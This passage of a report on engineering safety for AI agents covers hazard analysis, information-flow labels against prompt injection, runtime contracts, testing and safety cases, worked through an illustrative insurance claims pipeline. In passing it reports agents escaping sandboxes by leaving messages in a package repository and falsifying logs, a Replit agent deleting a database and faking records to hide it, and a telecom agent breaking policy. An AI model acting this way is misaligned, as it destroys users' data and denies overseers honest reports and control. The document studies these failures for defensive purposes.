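The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which happened after Carlucci and colleagues wrote, does provide one detailed sequence of steps. But it fell far short of a catastrophe, and an analyst cannot estimate a failure rate from a single case. The analyst would also need to know how many similar evaluations ran without such an attack.

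The incident points to another weakness in scenario models. Murray and colleagues allow for several routes to the same harm, but for simplicity they set the chance of success by any unlisted route to zero. This is a poor assumption for persistent agents that search for new routes when blocked, though it may be tolerable for common types of cybercrime. An analyst listing the ways out of OpenAI's sandboxes in June might well have left out messages in a package repository. The calculated risk would then have been too low, however carefully experts had estimated the other routes.

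### What scales, ranges and experts can still support

An organisation can often make a decision without an exact probability. Suppose the insurer's engineers believe the chance of a retry loop costing $1.2 million is between 1% and 20% a year. The expected loss is then between $12,000 and $240,000 a year, so a $5,000-a-year automatic stop that prevents the loop is worth buying anywhere in that range. If the stop cost $50,000 a year, the insurer would only need to know whether the chance is above about 4% (50,000 / 1,200,000), and the engineers could ignore the difference between 10% and 20%.

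Severity scales are useful even when likelihoods are guesswork. They let an assessor separate hazards that cost money from hazards that could kill people or cause irreversible harm, and investigate the second group first. A severity estimate may also be better supported than a likelihood estimate. The insurer can calculate the $1.2 million from its payment rate and review limit without knowing how often the loop will occur.

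Early estimates of AI risk have to rely heavily on experts because there are few precedents, according to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which cites the American nuclear regulator's use of the same approach. Experts are more useful when they estimate one step at a time and record their reasons. If one engineer puts the chance of a late bank confirmation at 1% a day and another at 30%, the insurer can check the bank's records. There may be no records to check if they disagree about whether a future model would try to disable its monitoring, and their disagreement would then be more informative than an average of their answers. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that people are poor at telling very small probabilities apart, and that nobody can properly validate estimates of events that have not yet happened.

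For loss of control, a company can run a control evaluation, in which a red team has the model attempt harm and the company measures how often its safeguards stop the attempt and how long they take. The measured probability is conditional on the model making an attempt, so the company cannot use it to predict how often loss of control will happen. The company can use it to compare safeguards, for example if one stops 99 attempts in 100 and another stops only 60, but the comparison covers only the routes the testers thought to try.

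## Turning hazards into limits that software enforces

An insurer can limit a hazard without knowing how often it will occur. One safety constraint from the STPA of the illustrative claims pipeline is that every payment instruction must match an amount the insurer owes and has not yet paid. Checking this in the harness, the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, is safer than relying on the payment agent's instructions, which the model might misread or ignore. When the agent requests a payment, the harness compares the request with the insurer's records and sends the money only if the two match.

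The engineers first have to restate the constraint in terms of what the harness can observe: the tool the agent is calling, the arguments, the earlier calls and, with some extra work, the origin of the data. For example, "The insurer owes the money" might become "the claim has an approved amount, and the harness has sent no earlier payment for it".

Such a rule rejects a second payment for the same claim, whatever caused the agent to attempt it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* points out that a model's mistake or an instruction planted by an attacker can trigger any action that a user can request.

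### A calendar agent that reveals a medical appointment

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn hazards into enforceable limits for an agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent has three tools, to list events, update an event and send an email. A user adds an "STD treatment appointment" at noon the next day, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then emails Bob about the change and mentions the appointment.

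This example involves no attacker, and the agent had permission for every call. It had to read the calendar and send emails to do its job. The leak occurs because information from one call ends up in another.

Doshi and colleagues use an adapted form of STPA to anticipate the leak. They list the people the agent affects, what each values, and the loss that would follow if the agent failed to respect it. The user values privacy, and the people at the meeting value prompt news of changes. They therefore require the agent to include only essential details in notification emails, with no private information unless the user authorises it, and to promptly tell everyone attending an event when it changes.

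Software cannot check words like "essential" and "promptly", so Doshi and colleagues turn the requirements into more exact rules:

- **Data flow:** The details of an event are private to the people attending it. Anything derived from them is at least as private, and no email may contain information that its recipient is not allowed to have.
- **Call order:** Directly after each update, the agent must send one email to every person attending the event.

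To apply the data-flow rule, the harness needs information about what each tool does and what kind of data it returns. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, offers only optional hints about this. Doshi and colleagues would require every tool to carry labels for its capabilities (such as read-only or read-write), the confidentiality of its data, and whether its output is verified or untrusted. A general rule, not specific to calendars, could then block any flow from data labelled "private" to a tool labelled "external write". If a label is "unsure", the harness can ask the user.

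Under these rules, the appointment's details are private to the user, but Bob is allowed to know about the meeting. After the agent moves the meeting, the order rule requires an email to Bob. If the draft mentions the appointment, the flow rule blocks the email. The agent can still send an email that says only that the meeting is now at three.

However, the harness cannot reliably trace which parts of the calendar influenced which parts of an email. If it treats everything the model has read as a possible influence on the draft, it has to block the harmless email too. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes, or asking the user to confirm. They also mention a cautious rule that forbids any email after the agent has listed events. But developers have to check their rules together. Combined with the order rule, this one would prevent the agent from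 moving a meeting it had just looked up, because the agent would have to notify Bob but could not email him.

Doshi and colleagues did this in Alloy, a language for writing logical models of software. Their model contains the tools, messages and labels, and Alloy searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the model left out the rules, but found none when the rules were included. With the rules in place, the agent could still reschedule an event and email the participants.

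This shows that the rules work in the model if the labels are correct and every call passes through the check. Doshi and colleagues did not use a language model, and they left the program that would intercept real calls to future work. They also had yet to study how much effort the labels would take or how often the rules would interrupt people. They limit their proposal to agents with a narrow task, since it is hard to write precise rules for an agent that might do anything.

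Microsoft has since built prototypes of some of the missing parts. It worked with GitHub to add labels to the results of GitHub's tools, and GitHub's command-line coding agent can check these labels before it calls a tool. The check can allow the call, deny it or ask a person. It is experimental and covers only selected tools.

### How labels follow the data

Information-flow control, the general technique behind the calendar's data-flow rule, is decades older than language models. Each piece of data carries labels, and anything made from several pieces gets a label at least as restrictive as each of theirs. If x and y have labels ℓ(x) and ℓ(y), then data derived from both has the label

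ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y),

where ⊔ means the least restrictive label that respects both. For trust, combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. For confidentiality, a label can list the permitted readers, and combining data leaves only the readers that both lists share.

In Microsoft's example, an agent handles Alex's unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not supposed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, its reply has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The harness does not let the agent send that reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send him the reply.

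Trust labels are the main defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent will read. A strict rule lets an agent take consequential actions only if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision. A looser rule blocks an email only after the agent has read both untrusted text and sensitive data. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested the looser rule against five attacks. None succeeded, and the agent completed its ordinary task each time, but five attacks are too few to estimate a failure rate.

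Order rules need only a record of earlier calls, not labels on data. They can forbid a call once another has been made, require one call before another, or limit how often a call may happen. For the insurer, a useful order rule would forbid the harness from sending a second payment for a claim until the bank confirms that the first one failed. This would stop the retry loop even if each attempt had a new reference number.

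### What a tested system stops and what it costs

The best-tested systems combine labels with a way to keep untrusted text from the model that makes decisions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that stores untrusted tool results in variables. The planning model sees only a variable's name, but it can pass the variable to another tool or have a second model, which has no tools, summarise the contents into a new variable. If the planning model has to read the contents itself, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted.

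Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. Against a basic agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded. Hiding data in variables reduced this to 21, and enforcing the rules reduced it to none. The benchmark's scorer still counted three successes, but the researchers discounted them after inspection. They discount, for example, attacks that achieve only what the rules deliberately allow, such as sending a Slack message with no link or confidential content.

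The protection made the agent less useful. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each version completed when there was no attack:

| Tasks | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Many of the banking tasks failed by design, because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a file and the rules do not let an untrusted file decide where money goes. An insurer has the same problem, since it cannot settle a claim without relying on documents from the claimant. Some other failures came from the model's mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, which reasons more before acting, the agent completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

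In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison is biased against the rules. A company would rarely let an unprotected agent send money without approval, so the basic agent's 98.8% on banking is realistic only if the company accepts the risk or someone approves each payment. They instead measure how many tasks an agent can complete without any approval when a person must approve every consequential action that the rules cannot clear.

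Rules make an agent more useful when usefulness is measured by the share of tasks it completes without human approval. On AgentDojo with the small model o3-mini, the basic agent completed 24.3% of tasks this way and FIDES completed 50.1%. PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that gives the planning model the rules, completed 59.1%. It can also prompt the user to vouch for a whole piece of data. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions.

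In the AgentDojo experiment, Kolluri and colleagues did not measure attacks on PRUDENTIA, but assumed that a person would notice and reject any harmful action that reached them. On WASP, a benchmark of simulated websites, they measured attacks and found that between 14.6% and 61.1% diverted the basic agent, depending on the model and the site. None diverted PRUDENTIA, and it needed no approvals. But the agent only had to upvote a post or comment on it, and never had to read untrusted text to decide what to do. Claims handling is much closer to the banking tasks.

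### Simpler limits and what they miss

An organisation can also limit harm without tracking data. The oldest advice is least privilege, which means giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. The intake agent does not need the bank credential, and the payment agent does not need permission to edit policy records. But least privilege cannot prevent harm that an agent does with permissions it needs, and the calendar agent needed all three of its tools.

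Making an action reversible gives people time to catch a mistake. If the insurer's harness held every payment for an hour before sending it to the bank, the operations manager could cancel a batch of duplicates. The manager gets a report every 30 minutes and needs ten minutes to act, which leaves 20 minutes to spare, as long as the report includes pending payments. The delay does not help if nobody notices the error within the hour, and a single overpaid claim would probably go unnoticed. Some harm also cannot be reversed, since Bob, for example, cannot forget what he read about the appointment.

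A spending limit enforced by software works even when nobody is monitoring the payments. The insurer is prepared to lose $80,000 to a payment fault, and the manager may take up to 40 minutes to stop one. The harness could therefore refuse to send more than $80,000 in unreviewed payments in any 40 minutes. In an ordinary month, with up to 7,000 such payments spread around the clock, about 6.5 would fall in each 40-minute period, for a total of at most $13,000. The limit would rarely delay a valid claim, even if storms tripled the number of payments. The harness has to count instructions as it sends them, because if it counted the bank's confirmations instead, a fault that delayed them would hide the spending. All copies of the payment agent must also share one limit. Even then, the limit would not stop a fault that made small overpayments at a slow, steady rate.

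Human approval can catch errors that no rule describes, such as an invoice for a repair that makes no sense. But people who see too many requests start to approve them without looking, and the insurer's reviewers are already short of time as the business grows. An attacker could also influence what the reviewer reads. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the request show where the data came from, using labels an attacker cannot change.

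Each of these safeguards is also a controller that can fail, so the analyst should run it through STPA again. Hong and colleagues did this with the monitoring they designed for their hiking application. They had planned a dashboard but found that nothing in the design ensured that an operator would check it regularly, or keep checking it after receiving too many notifications.

### The case for a runtime contract

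*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the harness enforce a two-part contract. The harness must prevent dangerous actions, and it must not accept a task as complete without evidence that the agent did it. The paper argues that developers should stop treating safety mainly as something to train into a model.

One of their examples shows why both parts are necessary. An agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database during a code freeze, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion. An approval requirement could have prevented the deletion. A comparison of the database before and after the task could have exposed the false report, but only after the data was gone.

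The harness must be able to check the evidence without relying on the model. If a coding agent reports that its patch works, the harness can rerun the tests. If the payment agent reports that it has settled a claim, the insurer can require the bank to confirm one payment of the approved amount. Until the confirmation arrives, the claim stays open and the agent cannot mark the payment complete or failed.

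Ng and colleagues would keep this evidence in a log of everything the agent does, which they call its trajectory. Each event eᵢ has a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the event and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

If someone changes an earlier event, the later hashes no longer match. But an agent that could rewrite the whole log could also recalculate all the hashes, so the insurer should keep the log, or at least a copy of the latest hash, somewhere its agents cannot write. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident experimented with falsifying their own logs.

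Ng and colleagues collected 52 publicly reported incidents involving agents and language models from March 2016 to January 2026. They judged that safeguards in the harness could have fully prevented 40 and partly limited 11. They attributed the remaining incident, which involved Meta's game-playing system CICERO, mainly to the system's own goals. In a separate review of 12 agent systems, they found that most recorded useful evidence, but only two, one of them a benchmark, documented a check on that evidence before accepting the work.

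The figure of 40 in 52 is limited evidence. Ng and colleagues decided after the fact what a working safeguard would have done, which is much easier than choosing that safeguard in advance. They acknowledge that the survey does not prove the cause of each incident. Some of the safeguards they count are filters that use models to recognise harmful text, and these can fail in the same ways as other models. A better-trained model might also have avoided some of the 40, and the survey does not compare the two remedies. It does show that many known failures included a step where software could have run a check, which is a good reason to build such checks.

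### Unforeseen hazards, wrong labels and lost usefulness

The most serious objection to enforced rules is that people can only write them for hazards they have thought of. One answer is to forbid everything the rules do not explicitly allow, but the allowed actions may still be enough to cause harm. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents needed to install packages, so a list of allowed actions would probably have included that. But permission to install packages also let the agents leave messages for one another.

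*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes the same limit for attacks. Its method fixes the rules before the agent reads any untrusted data, so an attacker cannot persuade the agent to ignore them but can still steer it among the actions they allow. In the tests, rules from an ideal source stopped every standard attack. Having a language model select the rules saves an organisation the work of writing them but gives up some of the protection. With model-selected rules, attackers who adapted their methods succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios.

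Labels can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it, so their labels were designed to fit the attacks. A company has to guess where an attack or a mistake will enter. GitHub's labels mark everything in a private repository as trusted, which would include a malicious document that an employee had pasted in. If outside suppliers write the labels for their tools, the company has to trust those suppliers.

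Even labels that start out correct can become wrong as a program runs. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found this problem in CaMeL, a system similar to FIDES. When a line of code that depends on a secret changes a variable, CaMeL marks the variable as secret. But if the secret causes the program to skip that line, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value now reveals the secret. Garby and colleagues built an alternative, with a computer-checked proof that it tracks labels correctly. Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The proof covers only how labels spread, so it cannot guarantee that a rule forbids everything it should.

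Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's rules halved the share of banking tasks it completed, while their own agent, with its rules always on, did about as well as CaMeL with its rules off. How much the rules reduce an agent's usefulness therefore depends a good deal on its design. Kolluri and colleagues are right that the fair comparison is with an agent that has to ask for approval, at least where mistakes are serious. Where mistakes are minor and easy to undo, a company may reasonably prefer the unrestricted agent.

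None of these systems protects against a model that misunderstands its task. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that information-flow control can replace human approval for security purposes but not in general. If every document is genuine but the assessment agent misreads the policy, the amount will be wrong even though the labels and the account number are correct.

### One rule for the claims pipeline

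Suppose the insurer uses STPA to identify another unsafe control action, in which the payment agent sends an approved amount to an account that isn't the claimant's. The insurer could respond with a rule that prohibits automatic payments to account numbers taken from uploaded documents.

The general rule against acting on untrusted data would be too strict here, because every claim depends on uploaded documents. The insurer only needs to restrict the account number. It already has a register of accounts that it verified when customers bought their policies. For an ordinary payment, the payment agent gives the harness a claim number, and the harness looks up the account in the register. The payment agent can request a different account, but anything the intake agent writes counts as coming from an uploaded document, because the intake agent reads the uploads.

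A customer claims $1,400 for a broken windscreen and uploads the invoice. The assessment agent approves the amount, which is below the $2,000 limit for review, and neither agent flags the claim. The payment agent asks the harness to pay it. The harness finds the customer's verified account, which ends in 4471, and sends the money.

Another customer also claims $1,400, but the invoice lists a new account for the payment, ending in 9026. The intake agent copies the number into the case file, and the payment agent requests a payment to that account. The harness holds the payment because the account number came from an upload. It shows a reviewer both account numbers and the document that contained the new one. The reviewer calls the customer at the phone number in the policy record, since a forged invoice could also contain a forged phone number.

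The customer may have changed banks, or a thief may have altered the invoice. The harness holds the payment in either case, and the reviewer finds out which happened. If 3% of the 7,000 small claims listed a new bank account, the rule would add 210 checks a month. The reviewers have time for these now, but they won't if the business keeps growing.

The rule would not stop the insurer from paying an inflated invoice to the right customer. It would also fail if an agent could copy the new account number into the register, because the harness would then treat that number as verified. The insurer therefore has to restrict changes to the register in the same way, so that only a reviewer who has spoken to the customer can make them.

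## Testing the system and arguing that it is safe enough

The insurer's rule on new bank accounts protects customers only if the harness applies it correctly. The insurer can test whether it does, but it also has to decide whether the results justify letting the pipeline pay real claims.

### What each kind of test can show

A component test checks one part of the system on its own. For example, an engineer could give the harness a claim number and check that it looks up the right account. The lookup is ordinary software, so it should return the same account every time. A similar test of the assessment agent is less informative, because a model can take different steps from the same starting point.

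*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers on validating agents and related systems. It argues that component tests still work for stable parts, such as tools and the programs that check an agent's output, but that passing them does not show that the whole trajectory is acceptable. In one of its invented examples, a medical agent drafts advice from a kidney test that is 105 minutes old, although the policy allows only 60, and this could happen even if the model and the laboratory database each passed their own tests.

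A simulated workflow runs the whole system on old or invented cases. This can expose a bad handoff between agents, but only in cases that someone thought to include. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) generate the cases from a formal description of an industry's regulations. For each regulation, they create one case in which the agent should apply it and another in which the agent should notice a violation. If the regulation contains a number, they add cases just above and below it. The insurer could do the same with claims of $1,999 and $2,001.

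In a pilot across four industries, including insurance, their scenarios covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around invented customers. The advantage over simply asking a language model for scenarios was not statistically reliable. An agent could pass all of their scenarios with more than half of the requirements untested.

Fault injection means breaking something on purpose and watching how the rest of the system responds. If an engineer delays the bank's confirmations in a test copy of the pipeline, the insurer can see whether the harness blocks the retry loop. Mirto and colleagues warn that a fault in an agent system can spread through plans, tools, memory and people. The engineer should therefore also check what the payment agent wrote in the case files during the delay, because another agent may act on it later.

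Staged deployment exposes the system to real conditions while limiting the harm it can do. Many organisations begin in shadow mode, in which the agent processes real cases but its decisions have no effect. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent this way at a Vietnamese bank to check new customers against sanctions lists. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches on a United Nations list. Their simulation then showed that a faulty rule was dropping the accents from Vietnamese names. Shadow mode can't show how people outside the organisation would react to the agent's decisions, because those decisions have no effect. The insurer, for example, would not learn whether claimants start to inflate their estimates once they notice that small claims go through unchecked.

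OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages for a new model: research in sandboxes, use by employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI relies most on sandboxing during training and more on the model's alignment once it has wider access, so evidence that the sandbox contained the model during training is not enough to justify release.

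Trajectory review examines the steps an agent took, even if the result was right. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) studies 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent from a telecom benchmark. In one run, the agent read that a phone line's contract had ended and restored the line anyway, which the company's policy forbids. The benchmark scored the run as a success because it required only that the agent hand the customer over to a person. The benchmark counted 22 of 30 runs with this violation as successes.

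A reviewer who checks an agent against a list of rules can also miss a bad decision. In another run, the agent read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes and told the customer that plenty was left. It then sold the customer another gigabyte for $2. The agent had checked the customer's usage and the price, as the rules required, so a reviewer could find the error only by comparing the sale with the agent's reasons for it.

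The benchmark's scoring marked 231 of the 456 runs as failures. Adding a rule checker, a check on the agent's reasons and a program that predicts failure from a run's early steps raised the number of flagged runs to 407, which shows how much a check on outcomes alone can miss. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, so the counts are a poor guide to how often current agents fail.

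### What a passed test supports

Huang defines a deployment as a model with its settings, its prompt, the policies it works under, its tools, its permissions and its environment, including the people who use it. Changing any of these may change what the agent does. A passed test therefore supports a conclusion about the deployment the insurer tested, under conditions like those in the test. If the insurer raised the review limit from $2,000 to $3,000 after testing, it would have no test results for an unreviewed $2,800 claim.

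Even for an unchanged deployment, a pass does not show that the failure rate is zero. The telecom agent never broke the rule that it may make at most one tool call per message. The 456 runs consisted of four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to go alike, so Huang counts tasks instead of runs. The 95% upper bound on the rate of violations is then

1 − 0.05^(1/114) ≈ 2.6%.

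If all 456 runs were independent, it would be about 0.7%. Both figures assume that future tasks resemble the recorded ones.

Published research gives assessors little help in judging how far test results generalize. Of the papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed, 175 used simulated environments and only 54 used real ones. The main subject was how well agents behave in 105 papers, and whether evidence remains valid over time in only 14. These counts don't measure the quality of the papers.

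### From evidence to a case

An assurance case connects test results to a decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers often call it a safety case. Its main parts are:

- a claim, which is what the case is meant to establish;
- an argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim;
- evidence, such as test results or records;
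- assumptions, which the case relies on without proving them;
- defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare organisations and the managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted them. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which divides a main claim into smaller claims until each is supported by a reference to evidence. British regulation usually requires an organisation to reduce a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

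A safety claim has to match the decision it supports. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The company has to decide whether to fund more work, not whether to deploy the agent, so the case concludes only that an argument for the agent's safety could be made once the company has built the planned controls and they have passed their tests.

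### A case for the payment limit

The illustrative insurer wants to show that a payment fault will not cost more than $80,000 before something stops it. It begins with the retry loop, and with payments that no reviewer has approved:

| Part | The insurer's case |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the payment agent starts repeating payments, the pipeline will send at most $80,000 in duplicates before the payments stop |
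| Argument | The harness sends at most $80,000 in unreviewed payments in any 40 minutes, and the operations manager stops the agent within 40 minutes of the first duplicate |
| Evidence on the harness | With confirmations delayed and two copies of the agent running, a test harness sent 40 payments of $2,000 and refused the next |
| Evidence on the manager | The manager stopped the agent in time in all 20 unannounced drills |
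| Assumptions | Every payment passes through the harness, and all copies of the agent share one limit |

The argument is valid, since duplicates are part of the unreviewed payments and cannot exceed their total. But the evidence on the manager is weak. By the calculation above, 20 successful drills out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, and drills during office hours are little evidence of how the manager would respond on a Sunday night.

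That gives the case a defeater, because the manager may not notice the fault. In that case, the limit would renew every 40 minutes, and the harness could send 12 × $80,000 = $960,000 in eight hours.

The insurer answers the defeater by changing the harness so that the limit no longer resets automatically. Once the harness has sent $80,000 in unreviewed payments, it holds any further payments until the manager has checked those sent since the last release against the list of approved claims. A duplicate will appear as two payments for one claim. If the manager is asleep, payments stop at the limit and the loss stays within $80,000.

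The drawback is that valid claims would wait whenever the agent reached the limit and nobody was available to check. In an ordinary month, the agent would reach the limit at most about once every four hours, but if storms tripled the number of claims, it could reach it every 80 minutes.

The insurer also needs new evidence. It has to repeat the test on the changed harness and plant duplicates in the payment list to see whether the manager finds them. The claim still does not cover inflated estimates, which the comparison would not reveal.

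### When the agent chooses its steps or supplies the evidence

AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, applies safety cases to components built with machine learning. Engineers first work out what the wider system needs from the component. They then argue in turn that its safety requirements, training data, training, testing and installation are adequate. The insurer could use AMLAS for a program that reads the total from a photographed invoice. Its engineers can state how accurate the program must be and collect invoices representative of those it will process.

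An agent is harder to fit into such an argument. Mirto and colleagues identify three reasons:

- Nobody can list every acceptable sequence of steps in advance.
- Agents rely on plain-language descriptions of tools, which can change without anyone noticing.
- An agent with memory may act differently because of something it did last week.

An assessor can respond by arguing from limits that hold whichever steps the agent chooses, such as the insurer's $80,000 limit on total spending. It is much harder to find a limit that ensures the agent values claims fairly, so for that the assessor needs evidence from trajectories.

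The agent may also produce some of that evidence. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) points out that security practice assumes people are analysing an object that takes no part in the analysis. But agents now write tests, summarise logs and explain their own actions. Those explanations may not be faithful, a model's expressed confidence is only weakly related to its reliability, and prompt injection can distort how it interprets what it reads.

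If the payment agent reports that it has reversed every duplicate payment, the insurer should check the report against the bank's statement, as it does when the agent reports a settled claim. A second model would be a weaker check because it might read the same misleading file as the agent.

### A ledger of trajectory evidence

Huang's method keeps different kinds of evidence apart in what he calls an assurance ledger. Each entry names a requirement, the deployment it concerns, the runs to which it applies, and the standard of proof it has to meet. There are three standards:

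- An exact guarantee covers every possible run under stated assumptions.
- A suite result means that the requirement applied in at least a set number of recorded runs and that the agent never broke it.
- A risk bound means that the probability of a violation is below a stated value, with stated confidence, for a particular mix of tasks.

The ledger then gives each requirement a status. It is established if the evidence meets the standard. It is addressed but not established if some available method could check it but the evidence is missing, inadequate or shows a violation. It is unaddressed if none of the available methods can check it. Some entries from the telecom study show how this works:

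| Requirement | Deployment | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check data usage before selling more data | Original agent | Established for the recorded runs | It applied in 181 runs, with no violations |
| Do not restore a line after reading that its contract has ended | Original agent | Addressed, not established | The agent broke it in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied |
| The same prohibition | Agent with a gate | Established, under assumptions | The gate refuses the forbidden call |
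| The other 19 rules | Agent with a gate | Addressed, not established | Nobody has run the agent with the gate in place |
| Do not restore a line whose contract has actually ended | Both | Unaddressed | The methods can read the company's record, but the record may be wrong |

The gate is a program that checks each tool call before it takes effect. When Huang replayed the 30 forbidden calls, the gate rejected all of them. The guarantee depends on every call passing through the gate and on the gate keeping the record of the ended contract. The replay could not show what the agent would have done after a refusal. It might have explained the problem to the customer or tried something worse.

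For this reason, the ledger lists the agent with the gate as a separate deployment. Each piece of evidence is labelled with the deployment it came from, and no permitted step in the reasoning can change that label. A company therefore cannot combine the gate's guarantee with the original agent's clean results on other rules and claim that the new system follows the whole policy. In the insurer's case, the test of the harness whose limit renewed itself would stay in the ledger, but it would not count as evidence about the replacement harness.

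The ledger also prevents a good success rate from standing in for compliance. Let F be the event that a run fails the outcome test, V the event that it breaks a rule, and B the event that it breaks a rule but passes the outcome test. Then

P(V) ≤ P(F) + P(B).

An agent whose P(F) is at most 5% could still break rules in almost every run, so the assessor has to measure B separately. In the telecom study, B includes the 22 forbidden restorations that the benchmark counted as successes.

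Two methods that agree may also provide only one piece of evidence if one is based on the other. The program that predicted failures had learned from the benchmark's scores. It caught 161 of the 231 runs that the benchmark marked as failures, but none of the 30 forbidden restorations.

For the original agent, the study established 7 of 20 rules on the recorded runs. The 49 runs that no method flagged remain unexplained, and Huang does not count them as evidence of good behaviour. An unwritten requirement cannot get its own entry, and a badly written one can look satisfied. For example, the agent that sold unneeded data had followed the rule to check usage first. None of the methods could detect that someone had misled an agent with true but carefully selected facts.

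The study is a demonstration on a single telecom benchmark. Its twenty rules are one interpretation of one policy, and simplified programs replaced the checking methods that the ledger is meant to combine. Huang also helped develop most of those methods. The bookkeeping is still useful without them, because a team can record which version of a system produced each result even in a spreadsheet. The team still needs hazard analysis to decide whether the listed requirements are the right ones.

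### OpenAI's call for safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI describes as a goal it is working towards. It acknowledges that a safety case for an AI model is hard to make as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

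The proposal partly answers an objection Feakins and colleagues raised in March, that AI developers borrow the term "safety case" but mostly use it to justify releasing a finished model. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their design, and test flights are only part of the argument that they are safe. A safety case for a training run at least starts before the model is finished. Such a case is also relevant to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, in which agents did harm during an evaluation inside the company.

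Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the guidelines would be enough but thinks that following them fully would greatly improve on current practice. OpenAI has since reported introducing safety cases, but people outside the company cannot judge how strong they are without seeing the arguments and evidence.

### Confirmation bias and weak evidence

A team arguing that its system is safe may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. Feakins and colleagues discuss two related criticisms of safety cases. Greenblatt argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer needs only one compelling case and can then stop testing.

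Feakins and colleagues reply that Bowen and colleagues misread British military practice, which requires reassessment until a system goes out of service. But they accept the underlying danger that a safety case will merely approve a decision somebody has already made, which safety engineers call "paper safety". They propose starting the case during design, so that it records how the developers found and reduced hazards. This is partly convincing, since a team can still change the design at that stage. But a team that has worked on a system for two years may be even less willing to conclude that it is unsafe.

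The formal layout can also make weak evidence look as solid as strong evidence. In the table above, the manager's 20 drills occupy the same kind of row as the harness test, although they support the argument much less. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template that goes straight from evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument for why that evidence would rule out every such attack.

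Language models could make this worse by producing well-formed assurance cases with little effort. According to *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026), most attempts to automate writing these cases rely on what the model learned in training instead of documents about the product. The resulting arguments can be well structured but unsound or factually wrong.

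Several methods make a team look for reasons against its own claim. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes eliminative argumentation, in which confidence grows as the team finds and removes these reasons, called defeaters. That confidence is justified only if the team looks for serious defeaters, and a long list of trivial ones would be another way to make a weak case look thorough. Some AI researchers have suggested that reviewers also consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is too dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, because Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

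According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), OpenAI's guidelines assign someone from another team to look for weaknesses in the safety case and write a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. This is a stronger protection than asking authors to criticise their own work, although everyone involved still works for the company that wants the model.

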